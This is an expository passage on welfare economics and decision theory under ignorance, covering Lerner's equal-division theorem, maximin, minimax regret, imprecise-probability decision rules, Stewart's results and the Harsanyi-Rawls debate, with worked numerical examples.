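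A planner who knows which person has which utility function does not need maximin over matchings but can still use maximin over persons. This leads to the earlier split that equalizes utility, with $9.51 for the person with x and $90.49 for the person with √x.

A planner can also combine the two kinds of maximin. Suppose the planner cares only about the worst-off person and doesn't know who has which function. The $9.51/$90.49 split gives both people a utility of about 9.51 under one matching, but gives the worst-off person only 3.08 under the other. The even split gives the worst-off person 7.07 under both. This planner should divide the money equally, as should a utilitarian who uses maximin over matchings, though they disagree about what makes an outcome good.

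Harsanyi's best-known objection to Rawls concerns maximin over persons. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin over persons gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do the healthier patient far more good. The doctor knows everything relevant about both patients, so the example doesn't count against maximin over matchings.

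### Regret

A planner might care less about how low welfare could be than about how much better another choice would have been. A division's regret under a matching is the highest welfare any division could produce under that matching, minus the welfare this division produces. Minimax regret selects the division whose largest regret across all matchings is smallest.

In the $100 example, the best attainable welfare is 100.25 regardless of which person has which function. The even split therefore has a regret of 43.18 under both matchings. The lopsided split has a regret of zero if the larger share goes to the right person and 90.01 if it doesn't, so minimax regret favours the even split, as maximin does.

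In Lerner's problem, minimizing the largest regret always selects the same division as maximizing the lowest welfare. If people exchanged utility functions, the planner could exchange their shares of the best division too, and a symmetric welfare function would give the same value as before. The best attainable welfare is therefore the same number M under every matching of functions to people. Regret is M minus welfare, so it is largest where welfare is lowest. The planner doesn't need to know the list of functions. M may differ between lists, but equal division minimizes the largest regret on each list, and therefore over all of them.

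Manski points out that maximin and minimax regret agree only in certain special cases. They differ in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024). The planner in that paper knows everyone's utility under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, and knows from a vote who prefers a proposed policy, but not by how much. Under maximin, the planner always keeps the status quo, because the supporters might gain almost nothing and the opponents might lose everything. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts the proposal if the share of people voting for it is higher than average utility under the status quo. For example, the planner would adopt it if average utility is 0.6 and 70 percent vote in favour.

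Breaking the symmetry of the $100 example produces the same kind of disagreement. Suppose a legal cap prevents the first person from receiving more than $40. Maximin then gives that person the full $40, because welfare is lower if they have utility x, and in that case giving them more money raises it. Minimax regret gives them only about $22. If they turn out to have utility √x, giving them $40 leaves welfare 33.93 below the best attainable, while giving them $22 keeps the shortfall below 18 under either matching.

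Minimax regret has the drawback that ruling out divisions the planner would not have chosen can change the one it does choose. Suppose, in this version of the example, that another law now guarantees the first person at least $10. The planner was already going to give them more than that, but the law lowers the best attainable welfare when the first person has √x, and so lowers the regret of every remaining division in that case. Their recommended share rises from about $22 to $25.50. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) warns that firms could exploit this when a planner chooses which of their projects to fund, because adding a project that has no chance of selection can change which of the others the planner selects.

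By dividing money equally, Lerner's planner can hedge and still give everyone the same amount. Other ways of hedging can mean treating similar people differently. In Manski (2025), *What is the general Welfare?*, a planner has to assign people who look identical to one of two treatments without knowing which is better. The planner minimizes the largest regret by giving some people one treatment and the rest the other. Everyone has the same chance of receiving each treatment, but they don't all receive the same one.

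### Objections to maximin as a decision rule

Harsanyi thought that maximin was irrational in everyday life. Suppose you live in New York and can have either a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent job in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, you must fly out the next day, and there is a tiny chance that the plane will crash. Under maximin, you should take the New York job, however small the chance of a crash and however much you prefer the Chicago job. Harsanyi objected that your choice shouldn't depend entirely on an unlikely event regardless of how unlikely you think it is.

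Stewart gives a more abstract example, adapted from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's book *Games and Decisions* (1957). There are a hundred possible states of the world. One option yields 10⁻⁷ in the first state and 10⁶⁰ in each of the other 99. The other option yields 10⁻⁶ in every state. Maximin ranks the second option higher because its worst outcome, 10⁻⁶, is slightly better than the first option's worst outcome, 10⁻⁷.

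Stewart replies that the example depends heavily on utility being measurable. If the numbers only rank the outcomes, we could replace 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶⁰ with 1, 2 and 3 without losing information. The choice is then between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and caution looks less foolish. It is also hard to judge the choice without any idea of how likely the states are. The example seems so clear partly because we apply the principle of indifference and so see 99 states as more probable than one.

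It would be odd for a planner who adds up people's utilities to give the reply about measurement and say that differences in the total mean nothing. Adding utilities already assumes that differences in utility are meaningful and comparable. But a utilitarian planner can answer that this sort of case can't arise in Lerner's problem. If the utility functions are concave, equal division gives at least as much welfare as any other division gives on average over all the matchings. An unequal division that was vastly better under 99 percent of the matchings and only slightly worse under the rest would have a higher average than equal division, so no such division can exist.

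Harsanyi's point about unlikely events is harder to answer. Suppose the planner has good evidence that the first person has x, and puts the probability at 99 percent. The lopsided split then has an expected welfare of about 99.35. Maximin and minimax regret still recommend the even split, which has a welfare of 57.07, because the other matching remains possible. Both rules work well here when the planner has no evidence about who is who, but they can lose a lot of welfare when there is some.

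Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first implies that you think the candidate has at least an even chance. Similarly, Harsanyi says, a person who follows maximin acts as though the worst possibility were certain or nearly so.

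That description doesn't fit a planner who divides the $100 equally, since an even split does equally well under either matching. Maximizing expected welfare would lead to this choice only if p were one half, so Harsanyi could reply that the planner is using Lerner's equal probabilities without admitting it. But the planner would make the same choice after learning that p was 0.99, so we can't infer the planner's beliefs from one division of money.

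Under rules like these, a planner usually has to treat each state as either possible or impossible, and a state that barely counts as possible can decide the result. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest softening the rules by giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. The planner multiplies welfare in each state by its degree of membership and then applies the decision rule.

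They find that weighting matchings by membership works better for minimax regret than for maximin, as the $100 example illustrates. Suppose the matching in which the first person has x gets full membership and the other matching gets one half. Weighted minimax regret raises the first person's share from $50 to about $66, which makes sense because that person is now the better candidate for a large share. Weighted maximin lowers it to about $30. Halving a matching's weight also halves its welfare number, so the less credible matching looks worse and the planner tries harder to protect against it.

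## Representing ignorance by a set of probabilities

A planner who does not assume that all matchings are equally likely can use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, the probability that the first person has the utility function x could be any number from 0.3 to 0.7. Each division of the money then has a range of expected welfare. Lerner's planner is the special case in which the set contains only 0.5. Under complete ignorance, the set contains every probability from 0 to 1.

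### Why use more than one probability

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley are the best-known defenders of this approach, called imprecise probability. Levi writes that it is sometimes rational to make "maximally indeterminate judgements" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses two coins to explain why one might represent belief by a set of probabilities. You have watched a hundred tosses of the first coin, and about half came up heads. You know nothing about the second. If you had to give a single probability of heads for each, by symmetry you might say one half for both, even though you have plenty of evidence about the first coin and none about the second. With sets, you can represent your belief about the first coin by 0.5 and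 your belief about the second by the whole range from 0 to 1.

*Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (De Cooman and Miranda, 2008) describes the same difference in terms of bets. One bet wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and the other does the reverse. If you know that the coin is fair, you judge the bets equally good, so you are indifferent between them. If you know nothing about the coin, you have no reason to prefer either bet, so you are undecided. Adding a cent to one bet will make an indifferent person choose it, but it may not sway an undecided person, because the cent doesn't settle which way the coin is biased. Someone with a single probability for heads is never undecided in this sense.

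A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that many people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. A set of probabilities can fit both, with red fixed at 1/3 and blue ranging from 0 to 2/3. People who judge each bet by its lowest probability of winning would make both choices, since red beats blue by 1/3 to 0 and "not red" beats "not blue" by 2/3 to 1/3. Not everyone accepts this explanation. People may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, and some experiments have found these choices less common than researchers usually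 assume.

Defenders of single probabilities can point out that your belief about the familiar coin is more stable. Seeing one more head barely changes it, but might greatly change your belief about the unknown coin. This difference doesn't explain why anyone would prefer to bet on the familiar coin's next toss.

The meaning of the set matters a great deal for Lerner's planner. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) calls probabilities imprecise if someone is committed to one exact probability but can't work out what it is. He calls them indeterminate if someone is clear that the evidence doesn't single out one probability, and so refuses to rule out the others. Suppose the planner has a single unknown probability and no evidence that distinguishes Ann from Bob. Every candidate for the true probability must then respect that symmetry, as De Cooman and Miranda note about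 cases of this kind. Only one half does, so the planner reaches the same probability as Lerner. The case for a larger set therefore depends on the probabilities being indeterminate, so that there is no single true probability to find.

### Describing the possibilities differently

In the earlier example, listing two reasons why Ann might have √x lowered the probability that she had x from one half to one third. A completely ignorant planner, who allows every distribution over the list, avoids this problem. The probability that Ann has x can then be anything from 0 to 1, whether the list has two items or three.

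Smaller sets generally do change. Suppose a cautious planner gives each item on the list a probability of at least 0.2. The probability that Ann has x then ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 if the list has two items, and from 0.2 to 0.6 if it has three.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of this argument by Jake Chandler for quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a team takes between one and two hours per job. If every time in that range is equally likely, the chance that the team takes less than an hour and a half is one half. We could also describe the team as finishing between half a job and one job per hour. If every rate in that range is equally likely, that chance is two thirds. Someone who allows every distribution can say in both cases that the chance could be anything.

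De Cooman and Miranda prove that only one set of probability distributions contains the transformed versions of all its members under every transformation of the possibilities. It is the set of all distributions, which represents complete ignorance. The theorem covers sets that are closed (they include their endpoints) and convex (they include every weighted average of any two members). Some transformations merge all the possibilities into one, which turns any distribution into one that puts all the probability on that possibility. The set must therefore contain such a distribution for each possibility. Because it is convex, it also contains every weighted average of these, which means it contains every distribution.

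Requiring a belief to stay the same under such drastic transformations is a strong demand. If the set only has to stay the same when Ann and Bob exchange names, then the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 qualifies, as do the interval from 0.49 to 0.51 and the single probability one half. A planner needs complete ignorance only if no way of listing the possibilities is better than any other, and one could reasonably argue that the matchings are the natural list for this problem.

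Walley called complete ignorance a "rather trivial" state and expected sets of probabilities that represent something just short of it to be more useful in practice. One reason is that a planner who begins in complete ignorance usually can't learn from evidence. This isn't a problem for a planner who must divide the money once, with no chance to find out more.

### Six decision rules

The division with the highest expected welfare may differ under different probabilities in the set, so the planner needs another rule. Several have been proposed, and all of them reduce to maximizing expected welfare when the set has one member.

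Let P be the set of probabilities and Eₚ(x) the expected welfare of option x under the probability p. We assume P is closed, so every option has a lowest and a highest expected welfare. The Γ in two of the names also stands for this set.

| Rule | Option x is admissible if |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | minₚ Eₚ(x) ≥ minₚ Eₚ(y) for every option y |
| Γ-maximax | maxₚ Eₚ(x) ≥ maxₚ Eₚ(y) for every option y |
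| E-admissibility | there is a p in P such that Eₚ(x) ≥ Eₚ(y) for every option y |
| E-admissibility, then Γ-maximin | x is E-admissible, and minₚ Eₚ(x) ≥ minₚ Eₚ(y) for every E-admissible y |
| Maximality | for every option y there is a p in P such that Eₚ(x) ≥ Eₚ(y) |
| Interval dominance | maxₚ Eₚ(x) ≥ minₚ Eₚ(y) for every option y |

An option is E-admissible if it is best under at least one probability in the set. Maximality is weaker. It requires only that no single rival be better than the option under every probability in the set, so the probability under which the option matches or beats a rival can differ from rival to rival. Interval dominance is weaker still. It rules out an option only if the option's highest expected welfare is below some rival's lowest.

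Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example that separates all six rules. You know that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7, and you have to choose one of six bets:

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
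| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Γ-maximin selects bet 5, which has the highest minimum expected payoff, and Γ-maximax selects bet 2, which has the highest maximum. Bets 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible because each is best for some probabilities of heads: bet 2 below 0.4, bet 3 between 0.4 and two thirds, and bet 1 above that. The two-stage rule selects bet 3, which has the highest minimum of the three. Maximality also permits bet 5, because no other bet beats it under every probability. Interval dominance permits bet 6 as well, although bet 1 has a higher expected payoff throughout the range. Only bet 4 fails every test, because even its highest expected payoff is below bet 5's minimum of 2.35.

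Some of the rules imply others:

- Γ-maximax implies E-admissibility. If x has the highest maximum, take the probability p at which x reaches it. No other option can do better than x under p, because its own maximum is no higher.
- E-admissibility implies maximality. If x is best under some p, no option can beat it under every p.
- Γ-maximin implies maximality. If y beat x under every p, the lowest expected welfare of y would be higher than that of x.
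- Maximality implies interval dominance. If the lowest expected welfare of y were above the highest of x, then y would beat x under every p.

Any option the two-stage rule allows is E-admissible by definition. Γ-maximin can allow an option that is not E-admissible, as bet 5 shows, and the two-stage rule can allow an option that Γ-maximin rules out, as bet 3 shows.

### Dividing $100 in complete ignorance

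We can now apply the rules to the $100 example, in which the utility functions are x and √x and the planner adds up utilities. In complete ignorance, they permit the following divisions:

| Rule | First person's share |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | $50 |
| E-admissibility, then Γ-maximin | $50 |
| E-admissibility | $0.25 to $99.75 |
| Maximality | $0.25 to $99.75 |
| Interval dominance | $0 to $100 |
| Γ-maximax | $0.25 or $99.75 |

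When the set contains every probability, an option's lowest expected welfare is its welfare under the worst matching. Γ-maximin is then the same rule as maximin over matchings, so it recommends the even split. Γ-maximax ranks options by their welfare under the best matching. The lopsided split has a welfare of 100.25 if the larger share goes to the right person, which is the highest welfare any division can reach.

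The first person's best share rises steadily from $0.25 to $99.75 as the probability that they have x rises from 0 to 1. E-admissibility therefore permits every share in this range, since each is best under some probability. Maximality permits the same range, because moving money within it always raises welfare under one matching and lowers it under the other. A division outside the range can be worse than another under both matchings. For example, giving the first person all $100 produces a welfare of 100 or 10, depending on the matching, while giving the second person 25 cents of it produces 100.25 or 10.24.

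Interval dominance permits every division. It would rule out a division only if that division's highest possible welfare were below 57.07, the welfare that the even split guarantees. But every division other than the even split has a welfare above 57.07 under at least one matching.

### Stewart's results

Stewart asks which of these results hold in general. Stewart keeps the assumptions of Sen's version of Lerner's theorem, but replaces equal probabilities with complete ignorance and adds the condition that no utility function falls without limit. Stewart first shows that equal division is always admissible under five of the rules, but not always under Γ-maximax.

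Γ-maximin permits equal division because, as shown earlier, equal division does at least as well under its worst matching as any other division does under its own. Equal division is also E-admissible, because the set of all distributions includes the one in which every matching is equally likely, and equal division is best under that distribution by Lerner's theorem. The two-stage rule permits equal division because equal division is E-admissible and has the highest minimum. Maximality and interval dominance also permit it, by the implications above. The $100 example shows that Γ-maximax can exclude equal division.

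Under Stewart's definition, a planner is completely ignorant if, for each person and each utility function, the probability that the person has that function can be anything from 0 to 1. With three or more people, the proofs need a slightly stronger condition. Suppose the planner knows only that the matching is one of the three in the earlier example of Ann, Bob and Cara, where each person has each function in exactly one matching. This planner meets Stewart's definition but has ruled out half of the six possible matchings. The proofs work if complete ignorance means the set of all probability distributions over the n! matchings.

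Other divisions can be admissible alongside equal division. If each person's utility equals the dollars they receive and welfare is the sum of utilities, every division of $100 has a welfare of 100, and even Γ-maximin permits all of them. Stewart's second result is that equal division is the only option Γ-maximin permits if group welfare is strictly quasi-concave, meaning that a blend of two different lists of utilities is always better than the worse of the two. If group welfare is strictly concave, equal division is also the only option the two-stage rule permits.

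To see why, suppose again that Ann gets $60, Bob $20 and Cara $10. Equal division is the average of the six ways of arranging these amounts. With strict quasi-concavity, the average is better than the worst of the six, so equal division has a higher minimum than this or any other unequal division. The argument also requires that more money always adds some utility. If everyone's utility stopped rising at $20, giving them $40, $30 and $20 would be as good as giving them $30 each. For the two-stage rule, strict concavity guarantees that equal division is E-admissible and that no other division has as high a minimum.

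Even strict concavity doesn't make equal division the only admissible option under the other rules. Stewart's proof of this measures welfare by the square root of total utility, which is not strictly concave because it doesn't change when the same total is spread differently. But the claim is correct, and it can be proved by measuring welfare as the sum of the square roots of the two people's utilities, which is strictly concave. In the $100 example, the even split then has a welfare of 9.73 under either matching, while the lopsided split has 10.69 if the larger share goes to the person with x. Γ-maximax therefore rejects the even split. E-admissibility and maximality permit any share from $8.08 to $91.92, a narrower range than before, and interval dominance still permits everything.

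Stewart mentions an example, published by the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, that gives a reason for welfare to be strictly concave. Suppose one indivisible good has to go to one of two people. We could give it to the first person, or toss a coin. A utilitarian is indifferent, since one person gets the good either way, but the coin toss gives the second person a fair chance. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal later built a theory of group choice in which the group prefers the coin toss.

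This example only weakly supports strict concavity in Lerner's problem. The planner there measures welfare after learning who gets what, and in Diamond's example one person always ends up with the good and the other without it. Any symmetric welfare function gives these two outcomes the same value, so the coin toss has the same expected welfare as giving the good to the first person. A more direct reason for strict concavity is that we may think it better for two people to have a utility of 5 each than for one to have 9 and the other 1. Stewart assumes strict concavity for the sake of argument and leaves its defence to others.

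### How the size of the set matters

Complete ignorance is an extreme case, and most planners will know at least a little. Suppose the planner in the $100 example thinks the probability that the first person has x is close to one half, but won't name a single number. The table shows the first person's admissible shares for sets of different sizes:

| Range of p | Γ-maximin and the two-stage rule | E-admissibility and maximality | Interval dominance | Γ-maximax |
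|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | $50 | $27.37 to $72.63 | $10.29 to $89.71 | $27.37 or $72.63 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | $50 | $1.86 to $98.14 | $0 to $100 | $1.86 or $98.14 |
| 0 to 1 | $50 | $0.25 to $99.75 | $0 to $100 | $0.25 or $99.75 |

A very small departure from equal probabilities makes a wide range of divisions E-admissible. Replacing a single probability with a range of two percentage points permits any share from about $27 to about $73. Complete ignorance extends that range by only about $27 at each end. Critics of Lerner's theorem usually have complete ignorance in mind, but under E-admissibility much less ignorance is enough to permit divisions other than the equal one.

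The width of the range depends on the utility functions. If they are 2√x and √x instead, E-admissibility permits only $49.33 to $50.67 when p is between 0.49 and 0.51. Even in complete ignorance, E-admissibility permits only $20 to $80, and interval dominance permits $2 to $98.

The first column of results in the table never changes. More generally, equal division is Γ-maximin for every set of probabilities that contains the uniform distribution, the one in which all matchings are equally likely. Call the uniform distribution u, equal division z and any other division y. Then

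minₚ Eₚ(y) ≤ Eᵤ(y) ≤ Eᵤ(z) = minₚ Eₚ(z).

The first step holds because u is in the set, so the minimum over the set can't be higher than the value at u. The second step is Lerner's theorem. The last step holds because equal division has the same welfare under every matching, and therefore the same expected welfare under every probability.

For the same sets, equal division is also E-admissible, because it is best under u. It therefore passes the two-stage rule, maximality and interval dominance. So Stewart's first result holds for any set that contains Lerner's distribution, not only under complete ignorance.

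The result for smaller sets needs a stronger assumption about group welfare. In complete ignorance, Γ-maximin selects equal division whenever welfare is quasi-concave, but the proof for smaller sets uses Lerner's theorem, which requires welfare to be concave. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that welfare is the square of total utility, and that p is between 0.49 and 0.51. The even split has a welfare of about 3,257, while the lopsided split has an expected welfare of at least 4,978 throughout the range, so Γ-maximin does not select the even split.

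Γ-maximin can also recommend an unequal division if the set doesn't contain the uniform distribution. Suppose the planner has evidence that p is between 0.6 and 0.75. Γ-maximin then gives the first person $98.14, which is the best share when p is 0.6. When every probability in the range is above one half, the worst case for a division that favours the first person is the lowest probability in the range. Γ-maximin therefore recommends the division that is best under that probability, regardless of the rest of the range.

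This can make the rule's recommendation change abruptly. If p could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.99, the planner should divide the money equally, although most values in that range strongly support giving the first person more. If the lower limit rises to 0.51, the first person's share jumps to $72.63.

### Choosing between the rules

Troffaes thinks it is hard to say which rule is right and suggests asking what we want from one. When the set of probabilities shrinks because the planner has become less uncertain, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance leave the same divisions to consider or fewer. Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax usually pick out a single option even in complete ignorance, and can switch to a different one as the set shrinks. Whether that is a defect depends on what the planner needs. A planner who has to divide the money today may prefer a definite answer, but may also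 worry that its definiteness comes from the rule rather than from anything the planner knows.

Levi defends E-admissibility against both maximality and Γ-maximin. Suppose you can take a bet that wins $55 on heads and loses $45 on tails, take the same bet with heads and tails swapped, or decline both. You have no idea how likely heads is. Whatever the probability, one of the bets has an expected gain of at least $5, so declining both is never best and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits declining, because neither bet is better than declining under every probability. Γ-maximin requires declining, because each bet might have an expected loss of $45.

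Suppose instead that the winning amount is $45 and the losing amount is $55. Declining both is best if the probability of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55, so E-admissibility permits it. Maximality gives the same answer as before, because it only compares options two at a time, and no option beats another under every probability in either version. Levi objects that maximality ignores an important difference between the versions, because no opinion about the coin could justify declining in the first.

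Maximality has the advantage of being more consistent when the list of options changes. In the first version, E-admissibility permits you to decline either bet when it is the only one offered, but not to decline both when both are offered. Under maximality, an option that is permissible against each alternative separately is also permissible against all of them together. Levi replies that we should expect such consistency only from someone who can rank all the options, which a person with indeterminate probabilities can't do.

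Troffaes gives another argument for E-admissibility, using bet 5 from the earlier example. If you choose bet 2 with probability 20 percent and bet 3 with probability 80 percent, your expected payoff is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than the 2.35 that bet 5 guarantees. No such lottery can beat an E-admissible option under every probability.

The dispute matters less for Lerner's planner than for a gambler. E-admissibility and maximality agree if every lottery over the options is also an option, but the planner does not need lotteries. Instead of randomizing between two divisions, the planner can average the amounts. Because the functions are concave, the average gives at least as much welfare under every matching. The two rules therefore permit the same divisions as long as the set of probabilities is closed and convex. Levi objects that Γ-maximin may recommend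 an option that is best under no probability. This objection does not apply here if the set contains the uniform distribution, because equal division is best under that distribution.

The rules can still disagree when the set isn't closed. Suppose the planner is sure that the first person is more likely than the second to have x, but can't say by how much. The set then contains every probability above one half, but not one half itself. Each of these probabilities makes it best to give the first person more than $50, so E-admissibility rules out the even split. Maximality permits it, and Γ-maximin still recommends it, because the probability could be as close to one half as you like. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues identify this as a general limitation of rules that compare options in pairs, which affects Γ-maximin and maximality but not E-admissibility. E-admissibility seems to be right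 in this case, because the planner has a reason to favour the first person and none to favour the second.

Another objection to Γ-maximin concerns decisions made in sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of an example by Adam Elga. You are about to be offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin you know nothing about. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if you apply Γ-maximin to each bet separately, you should decline both, because each might have an expected loss of $10. E-admissibility permits you to decline both but doesn't require it. Levi answers a similar worry by saying that someone who expects both offers should treat them as one decision, and that someone who doesn't expect the second has done nothing foolish by declining the first.

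Levi allows caution, but only after E-admissibility has narrowed down the options. On this view, a planner can compare lowest expected values to choose among options that their probabilities don't rank, without implying that the worst probability is the true one. Planners who care more about something else may use a different tie-breaker. This weakens the two-stage rule as an argument for equality, because a planner who rejects the second stage is left with every option from $0.25 to $99.75.

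Γ-maximax and interval dominance have fewer defenders. In the $100 example, Γ-maximax recommends giving one person almost everything and rates every choice of person equally, so the planner takes a large gamble with no reason to expect it to pay off. Interval dominance permits some options, such as bet 6, that are worse than another option under every probability. But it is quick to apply. With a hundred options, it takes 200 calculations of a lowest or highest expected value, compared with 9,900 for maximality. Since it never excludes an option that maximality would permit, Troffaes suggests using it to shorten the list first.

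### Good or bad news for equal division

Stewart offers two readings of the results. On the favourable one, Lerner's conclusion survives Little and Graaff's objection, because even in complete ignorance equal division is admissible under most of the rules, and it is the only admissible division under some. The planner doesn't have to invent equal probabilities or stop using probabilities.

On the unfavourable reading, admissibility is too weak to support equality. Under E-admissibility, the planner may divide the money equally, but may also give one person $99.75 and the other a quarter. With the functions x and x/2, even giving one person everything is E-admissible, since that is the best division if the planner is certain that this person has x. A completely ignorant planner may therefore act like one who is certain. Little and Graaff were right that Lerner's conclusion does not follow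 from ignorance alone, though they were wrong to say that nothing does. Lerner's conclusion also needs a cautious rule such as Γ-maximin, and a planner can reject caution without being mistaken about probabilities.

How serious this result is depends on what the theorem is for. A planner who wants to do as much good as possible can accept that several divisions are defensible and choose the even split out of caution. The result is a greater problem for someone who thinks that ignorance makes a choice impartial and that whatever an impartial planner may choose is fair. Most people would call a split of $99.75 and $0.25 between two people who seem exactly alike unfair. If they are right, Stewart suggests, then either choosing in ignorance isn't a fair procedure, or it is a fair procedure that can have unfair results, like a properly conducted trial that convicts an innocent person. Someone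 who believes in pure procedural justice would deny that the split is unfair, just as they would accept any outcome of a fair gamble.

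## Not knowing which person one is: between the average and the minimum

A chooser might know which utility function each person has without knowing which person they are. Suppose the chooser is one of ten people who will all live under one of two policies. Policy A gives nine of them a utility of 0.9 and the tenth a utility of 0, while policy B gives all ten 0.5. Average utility is higher under A (0.81 against 0.5), but the lowest utility is higher under B (0.5 against 0). The tenth person would choose B, and the other nine would choose A.

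### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi thought that we make moral judgments about a society by setting aside our own place in it. A wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make them a minor official is only expressing a personal preference. They would be making a moral judgment if they chose as though they were equally likely to end up as anyone in either system. Someone who chooses this way is an impartial observer.

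Mongin and Pivato state the argument as a theorem with three premises:

- The observer ranks gambles by expected utility, including gambles over who they will be.
- The observer treats living under a policy as a gamble with a 1/n chance of being each of the n people.
- An observer who was certain to be Ann would rank policies exactly as Ann does. This is the acceptance principle. To judge a diet rich in fish for the students in a dormitory, in Harsanyi's example, we have to ask whether the students like fish, not whether we do.

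The observer's expected utility under a policy is then U₁/n + … + Uₙ/n, the group's average utility, so the observer prefers policy A. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem leaves each person's weight open, whereas this argument appears to give everyone the same weight.

The observer needs a great deal of imagination. Mongin and Pivato point out that Alice could take on some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences, but presumably not all of them. If she also sets aside all her own preferences, it becomes unclear who is making the judgment.

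### Why Rawls chose for the worst case

Rawls called his version of this choice the original position. In it, people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their social position, talents or particular interests. Rawls argued that they should judge each arrangement by its worst position, because any of them might end up there. In the example, this favours policy B.

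Rawls objected to using probabilities without evidence, but he had more important reasons for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions under which he thought it rational to choose by the worst case: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the cautious option guarantees something acceptable, and the other options could be intolerable. Rawls later wrote that the lack of probabilities played a minor role and that the other two conditions were crucial.

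The choice between A and B therefore depends on what the numbers stand for. If 0.5 is a decent life and 0 means losing the freedom to practise one's religion, Rawls's conditions favour B, apparently even if the chooser knows the chance of being the tenth person is exactly one in ten. If 0 is still a comfortable life, the conditions don't apply, so they give the chooser no reason to ignore the average.

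Rawls denied that the people in the original position were unusually afraid of risk. He argued that ordinary people buy home insurance, and that the choice of principles for their society matters more than any insurance decision because nobody can repeat it or renegotiate the result. He thought even a keen gambler should choose cautiously, since someone born into a repressive society might not be free to gamble.

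Rawls also thought that a cautious choice would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi thought the opposite, because everyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who had given that person's interests absolute priority. Nine of the ten people could complain that they each lose 0.4 under policy B, but the tenth could complain of losing 0.5 under policy A, which is more than anyone else loses under B. Harsanyi's reply is persuasive only if many smaller complaints can together outweigh a larger one, which is part of what he and Rawls disagreed about.

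Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi were representing different moral ideals, and that neither had simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls (1974) likewise writes in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he defends the standard without relying on the rule.

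### Gajdos and Kandil's theorem

Gajdos and Kandil (2008), in *The ignorant observer*, ask whether impartiality alone favours Harsanyi or Rawls. They argue that each assumed an attitude to uncertainty that rationality does not require. Harsanyi replaced ignorance with equal probabilities, which means being neutral towards uncertainty, while Rawls looked only at the worst case, which means being extremely averse to it.

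Their observer considers every probability distribution over the n identities possible, just as Stewart's completely ignorant planner does with matchings. They prove that, under their axioms, this observer ranks policies by

θ × (lowest utility) + (1 − θ) × (average utility),

where each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The number θ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from one observer to another. Harsanyi's rule is the case where θ is 0, and Rawls's is the case where θ is 1.

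Policy A has a value of 0.81(1 − θ), and policy B has a value of 0.5 whatever θ is, so B is better when θ exceeds 1 − 0.5/0.81, or about 0.38.

Most of the axioms are standard. For example, the observer can rank all the options consistently, and prefers an option that is better under every possible distribution. Four others do most of the work. They concern allocations, which specify what the observer would get as each person:

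- Uncertainty aversion: if two allocations are equally good, a blend of them is at least as good as either.
- Anonymity: the observer cares about the utility levels that go with the identities, not about the names.
- Restricted mixture neutrality: if two allocations are equally good and the same distribution over identities is the worst one for both, a blend of them is exactly as good as either.
- Equal ranges: from the observer's point of view, everyone's utility has the same lowest and highest possible values.

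Uncertainty aversion and the standard axioms imply that the observer acts as though they had a set of distributions over identities and applied Γ-maximin, ranking policies by their lowest expected utility across the set. Anonymity makes the set symmetric. Restricted mixture neutrality then implies that it consists of all distributions in which each identity has a probability of at least (1 − θ)/n. To find a policy's lowest expected utility, we give each identity this minimum and put the remaining probability, θ, on the worst-off person, which gives the formula above.

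Restricted mixture neutrality is the most debatable of the four. Suppose three people can have utilities of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (½, ½, 0). All three distributions have the same minimum and the same average, so the observer is indifferent between them, although the last is more equal. Gajdos and Kandil concede that this is a weakness. An observer could instead give weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the worst-off, middle and best-off person. This rule satisfies all the other axioms and gives the last distribution a value of 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the other two.

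### What θ measures

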